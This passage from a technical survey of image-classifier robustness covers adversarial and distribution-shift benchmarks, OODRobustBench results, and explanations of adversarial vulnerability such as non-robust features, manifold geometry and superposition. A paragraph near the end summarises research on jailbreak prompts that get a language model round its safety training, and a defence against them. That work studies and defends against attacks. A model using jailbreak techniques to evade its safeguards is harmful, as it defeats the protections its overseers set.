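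For every network except the one used for filtering, ImageNet-A is a transfer attack from an old network. In Liu and colleagues' results, for example, VGG-13, an older classifier, scores lower than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs (69.6% against 75.9%) but higher on ImageNet-A (2.2% against 0.1%). ResNet-50 scores almost nothing on ImageNet-A because the creators removed the photographs it could recognise, not because it is twenty times worse at hard photographs.

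ConvNeXt-L, a much newer convolutional network, reached 41.3%, or 59.8% when first trained on a larger dataset. If someone filtered the original pool again to keep only images that ConvNeXt-L misclassifies, ConvNeXt-L would score close to zero on them. A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a network avoids many of ResNet-50's mistakes, but not how many of its own mistakes a new search would find.

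ImageNet-O applies the same filtering to photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keeping those that ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one of the classes. A model should reject these images, so ImageNet-O tests OOD detectors. It has the same dependence on one old network.

ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which were not filtered against a network. Only about a third of its 313 classes match ImageNet classes, and studies may differ in how they handle the rest. Liu and colleagues report 17.9% for ResNet-50, while Ruan and colleagues started from 35.9% for a network of the same design. Differences in training or choice of images could explain the gap, so ObjectNet scores from different papers are not safe to compare. ImageNet-V2 is an easier test that uses new photographs and was meant to repeat ImageNet's original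 collection process, but ResNet-50 still lost 12.6 points on it.

### OODRobustBench: attacking images that have already shifted

ObjectNet and ImageNet-C measure accuracy without an attack, and RobustBench attacks only ordinary test images. Li, Wang and colleagues combined the two in OODRobustBench. Their first kind of test uses an attack that the network trained against, but starts from shifted images. There are 23 such shifts, made up of the 15 corruptions and four alternative collections each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other kind starts from ordinary test images and changes the attack in one of six ways:

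- a larger budget than in training;
- a different way of measuring the size of the change;
- ReColor, which shifts the colours;
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly from their places;
- PPGD and LPA, two attacks that limit the change by an estimate of how visible it is to people.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on 80 sets of images (the original, the four collections, and 15 corruptions at five levels) and against the six new attacks. For 706 networks, this comes to about 60,700 evaluations. Running AutoAttack that often was impractical, so Li, Wang and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the networks from RobustBench, its results differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.16 percentage points on average.

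The table compares robust accuracy on ordinary test images, under the attack used in training, with robust accuracy under all other test conditions. It gives the average fall in percentage points and the predicted ceiling for future networks.

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall on shifted images | 18 | 20 | 27 |
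| Average fall under new attacks | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Predicted ceiling on shifted images | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted ceiling under new attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

The ceilings come from a nearly straight-line relation. For most of the image shifts, a network's robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts its robust accuracy on shifted images with an $R^2$ above 0.9, which means that a straight line accounts for over 90% of the variation between networks. Extending the line to a network with perfect robustness on ordinary images gives

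$$\text{ceiling}=\text{slope}\times100+\text{intercept}$$

We can roughly estimate the line from two CIFAR-10 networks. One has a robust accuracy of 70.7% on ordinary images and 44.4% on shifted ones, and the other has 43.3% and 25.3%. The slope is 19.1/27.4, or about 0.70, so the line reaches 65% on shifted images when robust accuracy on ordinary images is 100%. The full fit gives 66%. For ImageNet photographs in fog, the slope is only about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on ordinary images correspond to about one more point in fog.

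These ceilings are fairly speculative forecasts. The best network in the published ImageNet table had a robust accuracy of 59.8% on ordinary photographs, so the line extends about 40 points beyond any network used to fit it. Under noise, fog and contrast changes, the relation also weakens when weaker networks are left out, so the line fits less well for the best networks, where the fit matters most. Each ceiling is best understood as what present training methods would achieve if only the amount of ordinary robustness changed.

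Li, Wang and colleagues also conclude that progress brings diminishing returns, because the most robust networks lose the most points. Averaged over both kinds of test, the top network in their main CIFAR-10 table lost 30.6 points and the bottom one lost 18.3. But the two networks lost nearly the same share of their starting scores, 43% and 42%, so on these figures the top network lost more points because it started with a higher score.

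Some networks are far from the trend. One trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points of robustness under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd place to 57th. Three other networks trained with HAT didn't have this problem, so the method alone isn't the cause. A network trained with hypersphere embedding (HE) rose from 70th place to 3rd. Its average robustness under the new attacks was 46.2%, about 16 points higher than predicted from its ordinary robustness.

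That 16-point gain needs to go through the checks for weak attacks before anyone builds on it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, whereas each of these new attacks is a single method, and a training method that happens to make gradients less useful would look better against all the new ones. There is a small hint of this for MMA, another method with a large gain, which produced one of only two networks on which MM5 overestimated robustness enough for the researchers to switch to a stronger attack.

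Ordinary robustness is a poor predictor of robustness to some of the new attacks. It predicts robustness to larger budgets and other distance measures well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7, and it also predicts robustness to ReColor. But on CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, it has almost no relation to robustness against LPA and StAdv. A developer could therefore improve a network's RobustBench ranking without making it safer against an attack like StAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their brightness.

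The benchmark contains only images from classes that the network knows, so it includes no new content such as the chair or the television static.

### Does robustness to natural shift go with robustness to attack?

The OODRobustBench results show that, among adversarially trained networks, resistance to an attack on ordinary images largely predicts resistance to the same attack on shifted ones. But networks that cope well with natural shift mostly do not resist attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues attacked CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's separate ranking for corrupted images. It averaged 83.5% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack, but only 1.0% on ordinary images under attack.

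CLIP is a larger example. It became popular partly because of its good accuracy on new collections of photographs, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that standard CLIP had 0% accuracy on a set of images of everyday objects under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

The evidence on whether adversarial training helps with natural shift is more mixed. Taori, Dave and colleagues concluded in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that methods that help with artificial changes give little or no consistent improvement on real photographs. Only training on more data helped broadly, and even 1,000 times more data left most of the gap. They also recommended taking ordinary accuracy into account, since a better classifier tends to do better on every test. Liu and colleagues' results look different with that adjustment.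 All the figures are percentages, and the ImageNet-C column is one minus the mCE.

| Network and training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Art and cartoons | Sketches | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | 84.3 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 53.5 | 40.1 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary, with more data first | 86.6 | 30.6 | 59.8 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 63.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
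| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.2 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 40.5 | 27.9 | 30.7 |

The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L does much worse than the same architecture with ordinary training on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and corrupted images, but better on art and sketches. Liu and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off and suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape. That would help with drawings, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture.

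ResNet-152 has the same ordinary accuracy as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L but scores lower on every other benchmark except ObjectNet. This comparison is also flawed, because ResNet-152 is an older design and is closely related to the network used to filter ImageNet-A, which probably lowers its score of 6.4% on that benchmark. The first comparison is still the right one for a developer choosing how to train a given design, and it shows that adversarial training usually reduces natural robustness.

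Jia and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy in image-text networks. CLIP networks that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck on them, lower than standard CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a newer family with different training data and a different loss, did best in nearly every test. The networks compared were not matched pairs, so size and design may explain some of the differences between families. The audit also uses "natural" loosely. One of its test sets consists of synthetic animal pictures, generated from prompts that an evolutionary search wrote to make a classifier fail. Standard CLIP got only 38.3% of these crafted inputs right, but flaws introduced by the image generator may have caused some of the errors.

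Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy may come from the training method rather than from robustness itself. Nie and colleagues replaced only the first layer of standard CLIP with that of an adversarially fine-tuned copy, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention block as well raised it to 80.7%. Replacing deeper layers hardly improved robustness further, and on a collection of flower photographs both ordinary and robust accuracy gradually declined. They then built a version that keeps all of CLIP's weights and changes only how its earliest stages process the image. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, it beat the fine-tuned copy by 10.8% in ordinary accuracy and 4.4% in robustness.

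The two kinds of robustness also behave differently during training. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, adapted a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images to new tasks in seven ways and tested the resulting 231 networks as they learned. On a dataset of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Accuracy under PGD peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. In a separate experiment, they trained on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested on others. Accuracy on the other styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, with no comparable fall.

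The attack was weak by the standards above, with 15 steps, a budget of only 1/255 and no gradient-free check. The 10% is therefore an overestimate, but the weak attack probably doesn't explain the decline. Networks usually become more confident as they train, which shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy and would make later versions look more robust, not less. A developer who stops training when accuracy on new styles levels off will therefore stop well after the most attack-resistant version.

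### Reading the scores of one network

The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L also appears in OODRobustBench, where it came second among the ImageNet networks.

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78.0% |
| The same photographs, attacked at 4/255 | 58.8% |
| Shifted images | 44.7% |
| Shifted images, attacked at 4/255 | 23.4% |
| Ordinary photographs, average over six new attacks | 30.1% |

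The first two rows support a claim about typical photographs. Of those that the network classifies correctly, at most 75% (58.8/78.0) can withstand every permitted change. At least 41% of all test photographs are either misclassified already or can be made so by a permitted change, and an attacker may be free to choose one of those. The 58.8% also isn't comparable to the 75.28% of the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, because that network sorts images into ten classes instead of 1,000 and was tested against changes up to twice as large.

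On shifted images, robust accuracy falls by 35 points. Part of this drop is ordinary error, since the network gets only 44.7% of the shifted images right before any attack. But of the images it gets right, only 52% stay right under attack, compared with 75% on unshifted images. The shift therefore makes the network less accurate and also makes its correct answers easier to overturn, an effect that accuracy before the attack doesn't measure.

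The 30.1% is an average over six attacks, so it can overstate robustness against a real attacker, who needs only one that works. Five results of 36% and one of 0% would give almost the same average. Before relying on this row, a tester should find the lowest of the six results or, better, the share of photographs that survive all six attacks.

The network's second place means very little. It scored 26.72% overall, and the winner, a transformer called Swin-L, scored 26.74%. That difference is much smaller than the usual gap between MM5 and AutoAttack results.

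Its 14.1% on ImageNet-A shows that it shares many of ResNet-50's failures and that ordinary training would have avoided more of them. None of these scores covers images with new content or images that an attacker builds from scratch. Testing whether static can make this network confidently predict "school bus" requires a search that starts from static.

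## What the failures show about how networks generalise

Benchmark scores measure how often a network fails, but not why. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: networks learn whatever separates the classes, training does not constrain their behaviour away from natural data, and networks represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions. The explanations overlap, and the same experimental result often fits two of them. They matter to testers because they imply different things about which crafted inputs will succeed and what would stop them.

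### Features that separate the classes without describing them

A network could do well at telling pets from wild animals by detecting traces of a phone camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) uses this example to show how a network can be accurate without using anything people would recognise as relevant.

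Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard image collections are full of such features. Take a two-class task with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let a feature be any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

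$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose a feature averages +0.5 on cats and −0.5 on dogs, and a permitted change can shift it by 2. The feature helps distinguish cats from dogs, but it is non-robust because an attacker can push it to −1.5 on a typical cat. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using it, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

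If this is right, the changes that an attack makes are not meaningless noise. They contain real evidence for the wrong class, and a network should be able to learn from that evidence alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling a training set:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a new label, such as cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it a cat. People still see a dog.
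3. Store the altered photograph under the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

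To a person, nearly every label in the two altered sets is wrong, yet the networks trained on them did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. The last row is the most convincing evidence. If every dog is relabelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The result with random labels is less convincing because a little visible evidence for the new class can leak into the altered photographs, and another researcher measured a small effect from this leakage.

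In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept only the features a hardened network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a considerably robust network. Non-robust features may also explain why an attack made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

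The explanation doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing useful. The features may also be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses experiments in which people guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

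The relabelling experiment used small changes to ordinary photographs, so it doesn't test inputs far outside the training distribution. If the explanation holds for those inputs too, an image containing only the features that separate the classes should get high confidence, as many fooling images do. A network that learns what each class looks like, instead of only what separates the classes, should also be harder to fool with meaningless images.

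### Images on which two networks disagree

Golan and colleagues tested something very close to that second prediction. They started from random noise and searched for images that one network labelled as one digit and another network labelled as a different digit. Each network gave every digit its own probability, so it could also detect several digits or none. To make network $A$ see a 7 and network $B$ see a 3, they raised the score

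$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

If network $A$ gives 0.9 to the digit 7 and 0.1 to 3, while network $B$ gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the score is 0.8. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75 and called them controversial stimuli. The search needs no correct label, because two networks that disagree can't both be right. People judge the images only once, at the end.

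Thirty people viewed 720 of these images, each crafted against two of nine digit networks, along with 100 real digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, and could give every digit a rating of zero. Golan and colleagues then correlated each network's probabilities with each person's ratings.

Pairs of ordinary classifiers mostly produced images that looked meaningless to people, even when one of the classifiers had also trained on a varied set of non-digits. A generative network predicted the ratings best. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with it, people almost always saw the digit that the generative network had chosen. Splitting an ordinary classifier into ten networks, one for each digit, didn't produce the same benefit, so having a separate network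 per class doesn't by itself explain the advantage.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. In a second experiment, two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images from seven CIFAR-10 networks and 60 real photographs. A hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to model their distribution, predicted the ratings best overall, but on the controversial images alone it wasn't significantly better than adversarially trained classifiers.

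In both experiments, a tester who compared the networks only on natural images would have wrongly picked an ordinary classifier as the most human-like. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

### What networks ignore and people use

Controversial stimuli mostly expose features that networks use and people don't. Model metamers test whether a network discards information that people need. A metamer is a synthetic image that produces the same activations as a real photograph at a chosen layer, so that layer has discarded whatever differs between the two images. If people can't recognise the metamer, the discarded information includes something they need.

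In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that people often couldn't recognise metamers made from the late layers of leading networks, whether or not those networks had trained on labels. Other networks often couldn't recognise them either, and their success rate strongly predicted people's. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise.

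If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching several networks at once should remove them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even from late layers, while groups of ordinarily trained transformers didn't. But the study measured recognisability with other networks and image-quality measures rather than with people, so "recognisable" is a weaker claim here than in the earlier study.

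Nguyen and colleagues had evolved fooling images against the average of three networks without much trouble. This is consistent with the metamer result, because agreement between networks constrains an attacker much less when making fooling images. A metamer has to match a whole layer of activations in each network, while a fooling image only has to raise one probability.

### Leaving the data manifold

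Natural images occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, within the space of possible images. The second explanation for the failures is that training constrains a network's behaviour only on this manifold. If so, attacks should work by moving images off the manifold, and an attacker confined to it should succeed much less often.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the first part on a dataset with a known manifold. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that the same process could have produced. That image was nearly always the original letter, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. They got the same result on handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around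 each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems. Fifty neighbours span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions of a handwritten character, so a random change would also have about 97% of its length outside those dimensions. The attacks do leave the manifold, but almost any small change does too unless it is designed to stay on it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain why leaving the manifold should change the label so quickly. In their account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into it to put each training image on the correct side. This is easier than building a tall wall between the classes. As a result, every image has a boundary just above or below it, and the network confidently labels vast regions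 beyond that boundary that contain nothing recognisable. They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line or a plane.

Their model explains the relabelling experiment differently. Suppose every real photograph lies at height 0, and a network labels points above its boundary "cat" and points below it "guacamole". After training, the boundary runs at height −1 under the cats and +1 over the guacamoles. An attack moves the cats down to −2, where the network labels them guacamole, and the guacamoles up to +2, where it labels them cats. A new network trained on these images and labels must run its boundary above the moved cats and below the moved guacamoles. If it also leaves a gap of 1, its boundary runs at −1 and +1, like the old one, and it labels real cats correctly, as it would with any gap smaller than 2. So the experiment doesn't prove that the altered photographs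 contain features in any ordinary sense, although Shamir and colleagues note that the two accounts can both be true.

The evidence goes against the other half of the prediction, that attacks confined to the manifold should fail. Stutz and colleagues searched over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels, so that every candidate stayed close to the manifold. They still found attacks, although these were harder to find and made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. Madan and colleagues also found failures inside a training distribution that they controlled exactly.

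*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of attack on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' remaining accuracy under each attack.

| Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on a generator's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, on pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
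| Adversarial, on generator attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial, on both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the generator attack doesn't limit how much the pixels change, and a generator can produce flawed images that lie off the manifold.

Xiao and colleagues ran a fairer test in which both attacks had the same perturbation budget. One attack could change the image only along the 500 directions in which training images vary most, and the other only along the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy under the first attack and 22% under the second, so changes along the high-variance directions did more damage. With 1,000 directions and an adversarially trained network, accuracy was 58.74% under one attack and 66.43% under the other, but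 the paper is inconsistent about which was which. The first attack also stays only roughly on the manifold, because a flat 500-dimensional space is a crude model of a thin, curved region.

The off-manifold account therefore explains fooling images better than it explains errors in general. It fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that images a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in nearly every available direction. But it is no reason to expect a network to be safe on realistic inputs.

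### Three features in two dimensions

The third explanation concerns how a network stores features. Many researchers think networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature changes the readings of others. This arrangement is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three features, each by a direction of length one: cat by (1, 0), truck by (0, 1) and frog by (−0.6, 0.8). The network multiplies each direction by the strength $a_i$ of its feature in the picture and adds up the results. To read feature $j$, it takes the dot product of the sum with direction $v_j$, which gives

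$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

A picture with only one unit of cat gives readings of 1 for cat, 0 for truck and −0.6 for frog. Later layers can discard a negative reading, so the overlap causes no error. If an attacker adds 0.8 units of frog, the sum moves to (0.52, 0.64), which gives readings of 0.52 for cat, 0.64 for truck and 0.2 for frog. The network now labels the picture a truck, although it contains no truck and cat is still its strongest feature.

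Adding one unit of a feature changes the truck reading minus the cat reading by $v_i\cdot(v_{\text{truck}}-v_{\text{cat}})$. This is −1 for cat, 1 for truck and 1.4 for frog, so the most effective single change is to add frog, which is neither of the two classes. With three dimensions, the directions could all be perpendicular, and adding frog would not change the difference. The network would then output "truck" only if the picture contained more truck than cat.

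Natural images activate only a few features at once, which keeps the interference small. If this explanation is right, crafted inputs should activate many features in combinations that natural images never produce.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in 30 small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so the relationship held in both directions.

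Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet18 Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long list. It reconstructed the activations of hardened networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered photographs.

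This result doesn't separate the explanations as well as Gorton and Lewis suggest. If adversarial training removes non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, the network has fewer features to store, which makes the autoencoder's task easier. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on robustness.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) derived the best attack from the feature directions, as in the example above, and checked whether PGD found it. In small networks, PGD's attacks nearly matched it, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random directions. When the layer had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks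 depended on whether the networks had arranged their features alike. The transfer rate ranged from 5%, when the features in the training data were unrelated, to 98%, when strong correlations between them forced every network into the same arrangement.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared the effect on the classes it wasn't aimed at with the effect the overlaps predicted. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation averaged 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so the overlaps explained almost none of the pattern. Strong weight decay restored the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because the network then used only a few of its dimensions.

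Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. This is a reasonable reading, and more cautious than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition could be the primary cause.

### Does it matter if single neurons are clean?

Part of the original case for superposition was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, as do Gorton and Lewis, published an essay arguing that researchers had misread this evidence. A neuron famous for responding to both cat faces and car fronts may simply detect V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's report *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately)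 have one main function.

The Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Better tools and a different standard may both have contributed to the increase. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that neurons may still do something unexpected in combination. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

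This work weakens one argument for superposition, but it doesn't test whether interference makes networks easy to attack. Testers can learn only a limited amount from it, for three reasons.

The overlap between output directions doesn't depend on what individual neurons represent. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, so the 1,000 class directions can't all be perpendicular.

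An attacker can also exploit a neuron that detects one clear feature. If a network uses the same detector for pointed shapes to recognise both cats and cars, making a cat more pointed adds evidence for a car.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in the commentary *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the central claim allows for small offshoots and some use of low-level activations. An attack built from many weak activations would use these. An audit of a neuron's main function on natural text could miss them, so it would be useful to repeat the audit on attacked inputs.

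### Where language models stop generalising

It is hard to say what lies outside the training distribution of a model trained on much of the internet. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small language model only on clean children's stories, which should contain no misspellings. They then added typos and counted how many of a sparse autoencoder's features the text activated. The count was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo, and it rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, with no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text.

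They tested larger models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a single-character typo in 5% of the words in each question.

| Model | No typos | 5% of words | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 55% |

The strongest model lost the fewest points, but its number of wrong answers grew by the largest proportion, so whether better models are more robust to typos depends on which measure is used. The typos had a smaller effect on a version of the exam designed to exclude memorised questions, so some of the loss probably comes from typos making memorised questions harder to recognise.

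The typos were random, so these results measure ordinary shift. Suresh and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training. They picked the 100 autoencoder features most correlated with success on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3, though some difference was inevitable because the features were chosen for their correlation with success. Training the model to bring those activations back towards the pattern of unsuccessful prompts cut the success rate on held-out prompts from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU. But the prompts came from a fixed collection, and they did not search for new ones that worked against the retrained model, a test that most defences fail.

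The extra features fit the superposition account, in which strange inputs cause interference. But they could also come from the autoencoder, which was trained on ordinary activations and may need more features to describe anything unusual, even if there is no interference in the model itself. The same doubt applies to Gorton and Lewis's count of 351 features.

### Will larger networks solve the problem?

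*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) measured how robust accuracy, here the accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial changes, grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images. The best network kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The fitted curves rose slowly and levelled off near 90%, so on this forecast no amount of computation would bring robust accuracy to 100%.

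They then asked people to label attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attack had changed some pictures so much that they no longer showed the original class. A change of 8 brightness levels can be enough to do that in a 32 × 32 pixel picture. The gap between 74% and 90% is therefore a real shortcoming of the networks, while the remaining gap to 100% is mostly a fault in the test, since $S$ includes changes that alter the correct answer.

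Progress since then has been slow. In 2026, Bunzel reported 75.28% for the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which is only about one point higher. This may only mean that few groups have paid for much larger training runs, so it doesn't prove the forecast right.

Scaling without adversarial training looks less promising as a defence against attackers. Standard CLIP's accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack despite its huge training set, and attackers still beat KataGo when it used far more search. Larger models do handle much of ordinary distribution shift better, which is easy to mistake for progress against attackers.

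None of these scaling results covers inputs built from scratch. A study that measured how the effort of finding a fooling image grows with network size, and had people check the images, would be much more relevant to the threat from an attacker who can submit any input.

### Limits of current training and limits in principle

A failure shows a fundamental limit of neural networks only if it would persist under any change to the network, the data and the training method. Very little of the evidence is that strong. The theorem about ReLU networks applies to one family of designs, and using a different last layer can avoid the problem. The Go defences that failed were particular training schemes, and people can cope with the attacks that beat those defences.

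Other results suggest that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple distribution on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust, so the fragility there is due entirely to the training method. Stutz and colleagues found that networks didn't become less robust when more training data made them generalise better. They also criticise an earlier argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because that argument lets the attacker change an image so much that its true label changes.

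Superposition would make robustness harder to achieve, but not impossible. A layer with fewer dimensions than features has to overlap or drop some of them, and Gorton and Lewis argue that a robust network would have to give up some capacity. A larger network would have more capacity to spare, although nobody has shown how much larger it would need to be for realistic images.

Showing that robustness is limited in principle would require a proof that every classifier with a given accuracy must have errors close to most of its inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result for images with heavy noise added, but not for the original clean photographs.

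The most solid limit is that more examples from the training distribution cannot reveal which of two perfectly predictive features people care about. Suppose an animal's shape and a trace left by the camera both predict "pet" perfectly across that distribution. The network's design and training method then determine which feature it uses, and the choice shows only on inputs where the two disagree, which are the inputs an attacker looks for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether a network that relies on a real pattern that people can't see is making an error at all. For a tester, the answer depends on what the network is meant to do. A network meant to label pets has failed if it responds to the camera, however well the camera predicts the label.

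Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to build human preferences about features into training explicitly. Training on attacked images, outliers with no correct class or renders from rare viewpoints does this to some extent. Each kind of example adds information mainly about similar inputs, so the network's behaviour on other inputs still depends on its design.
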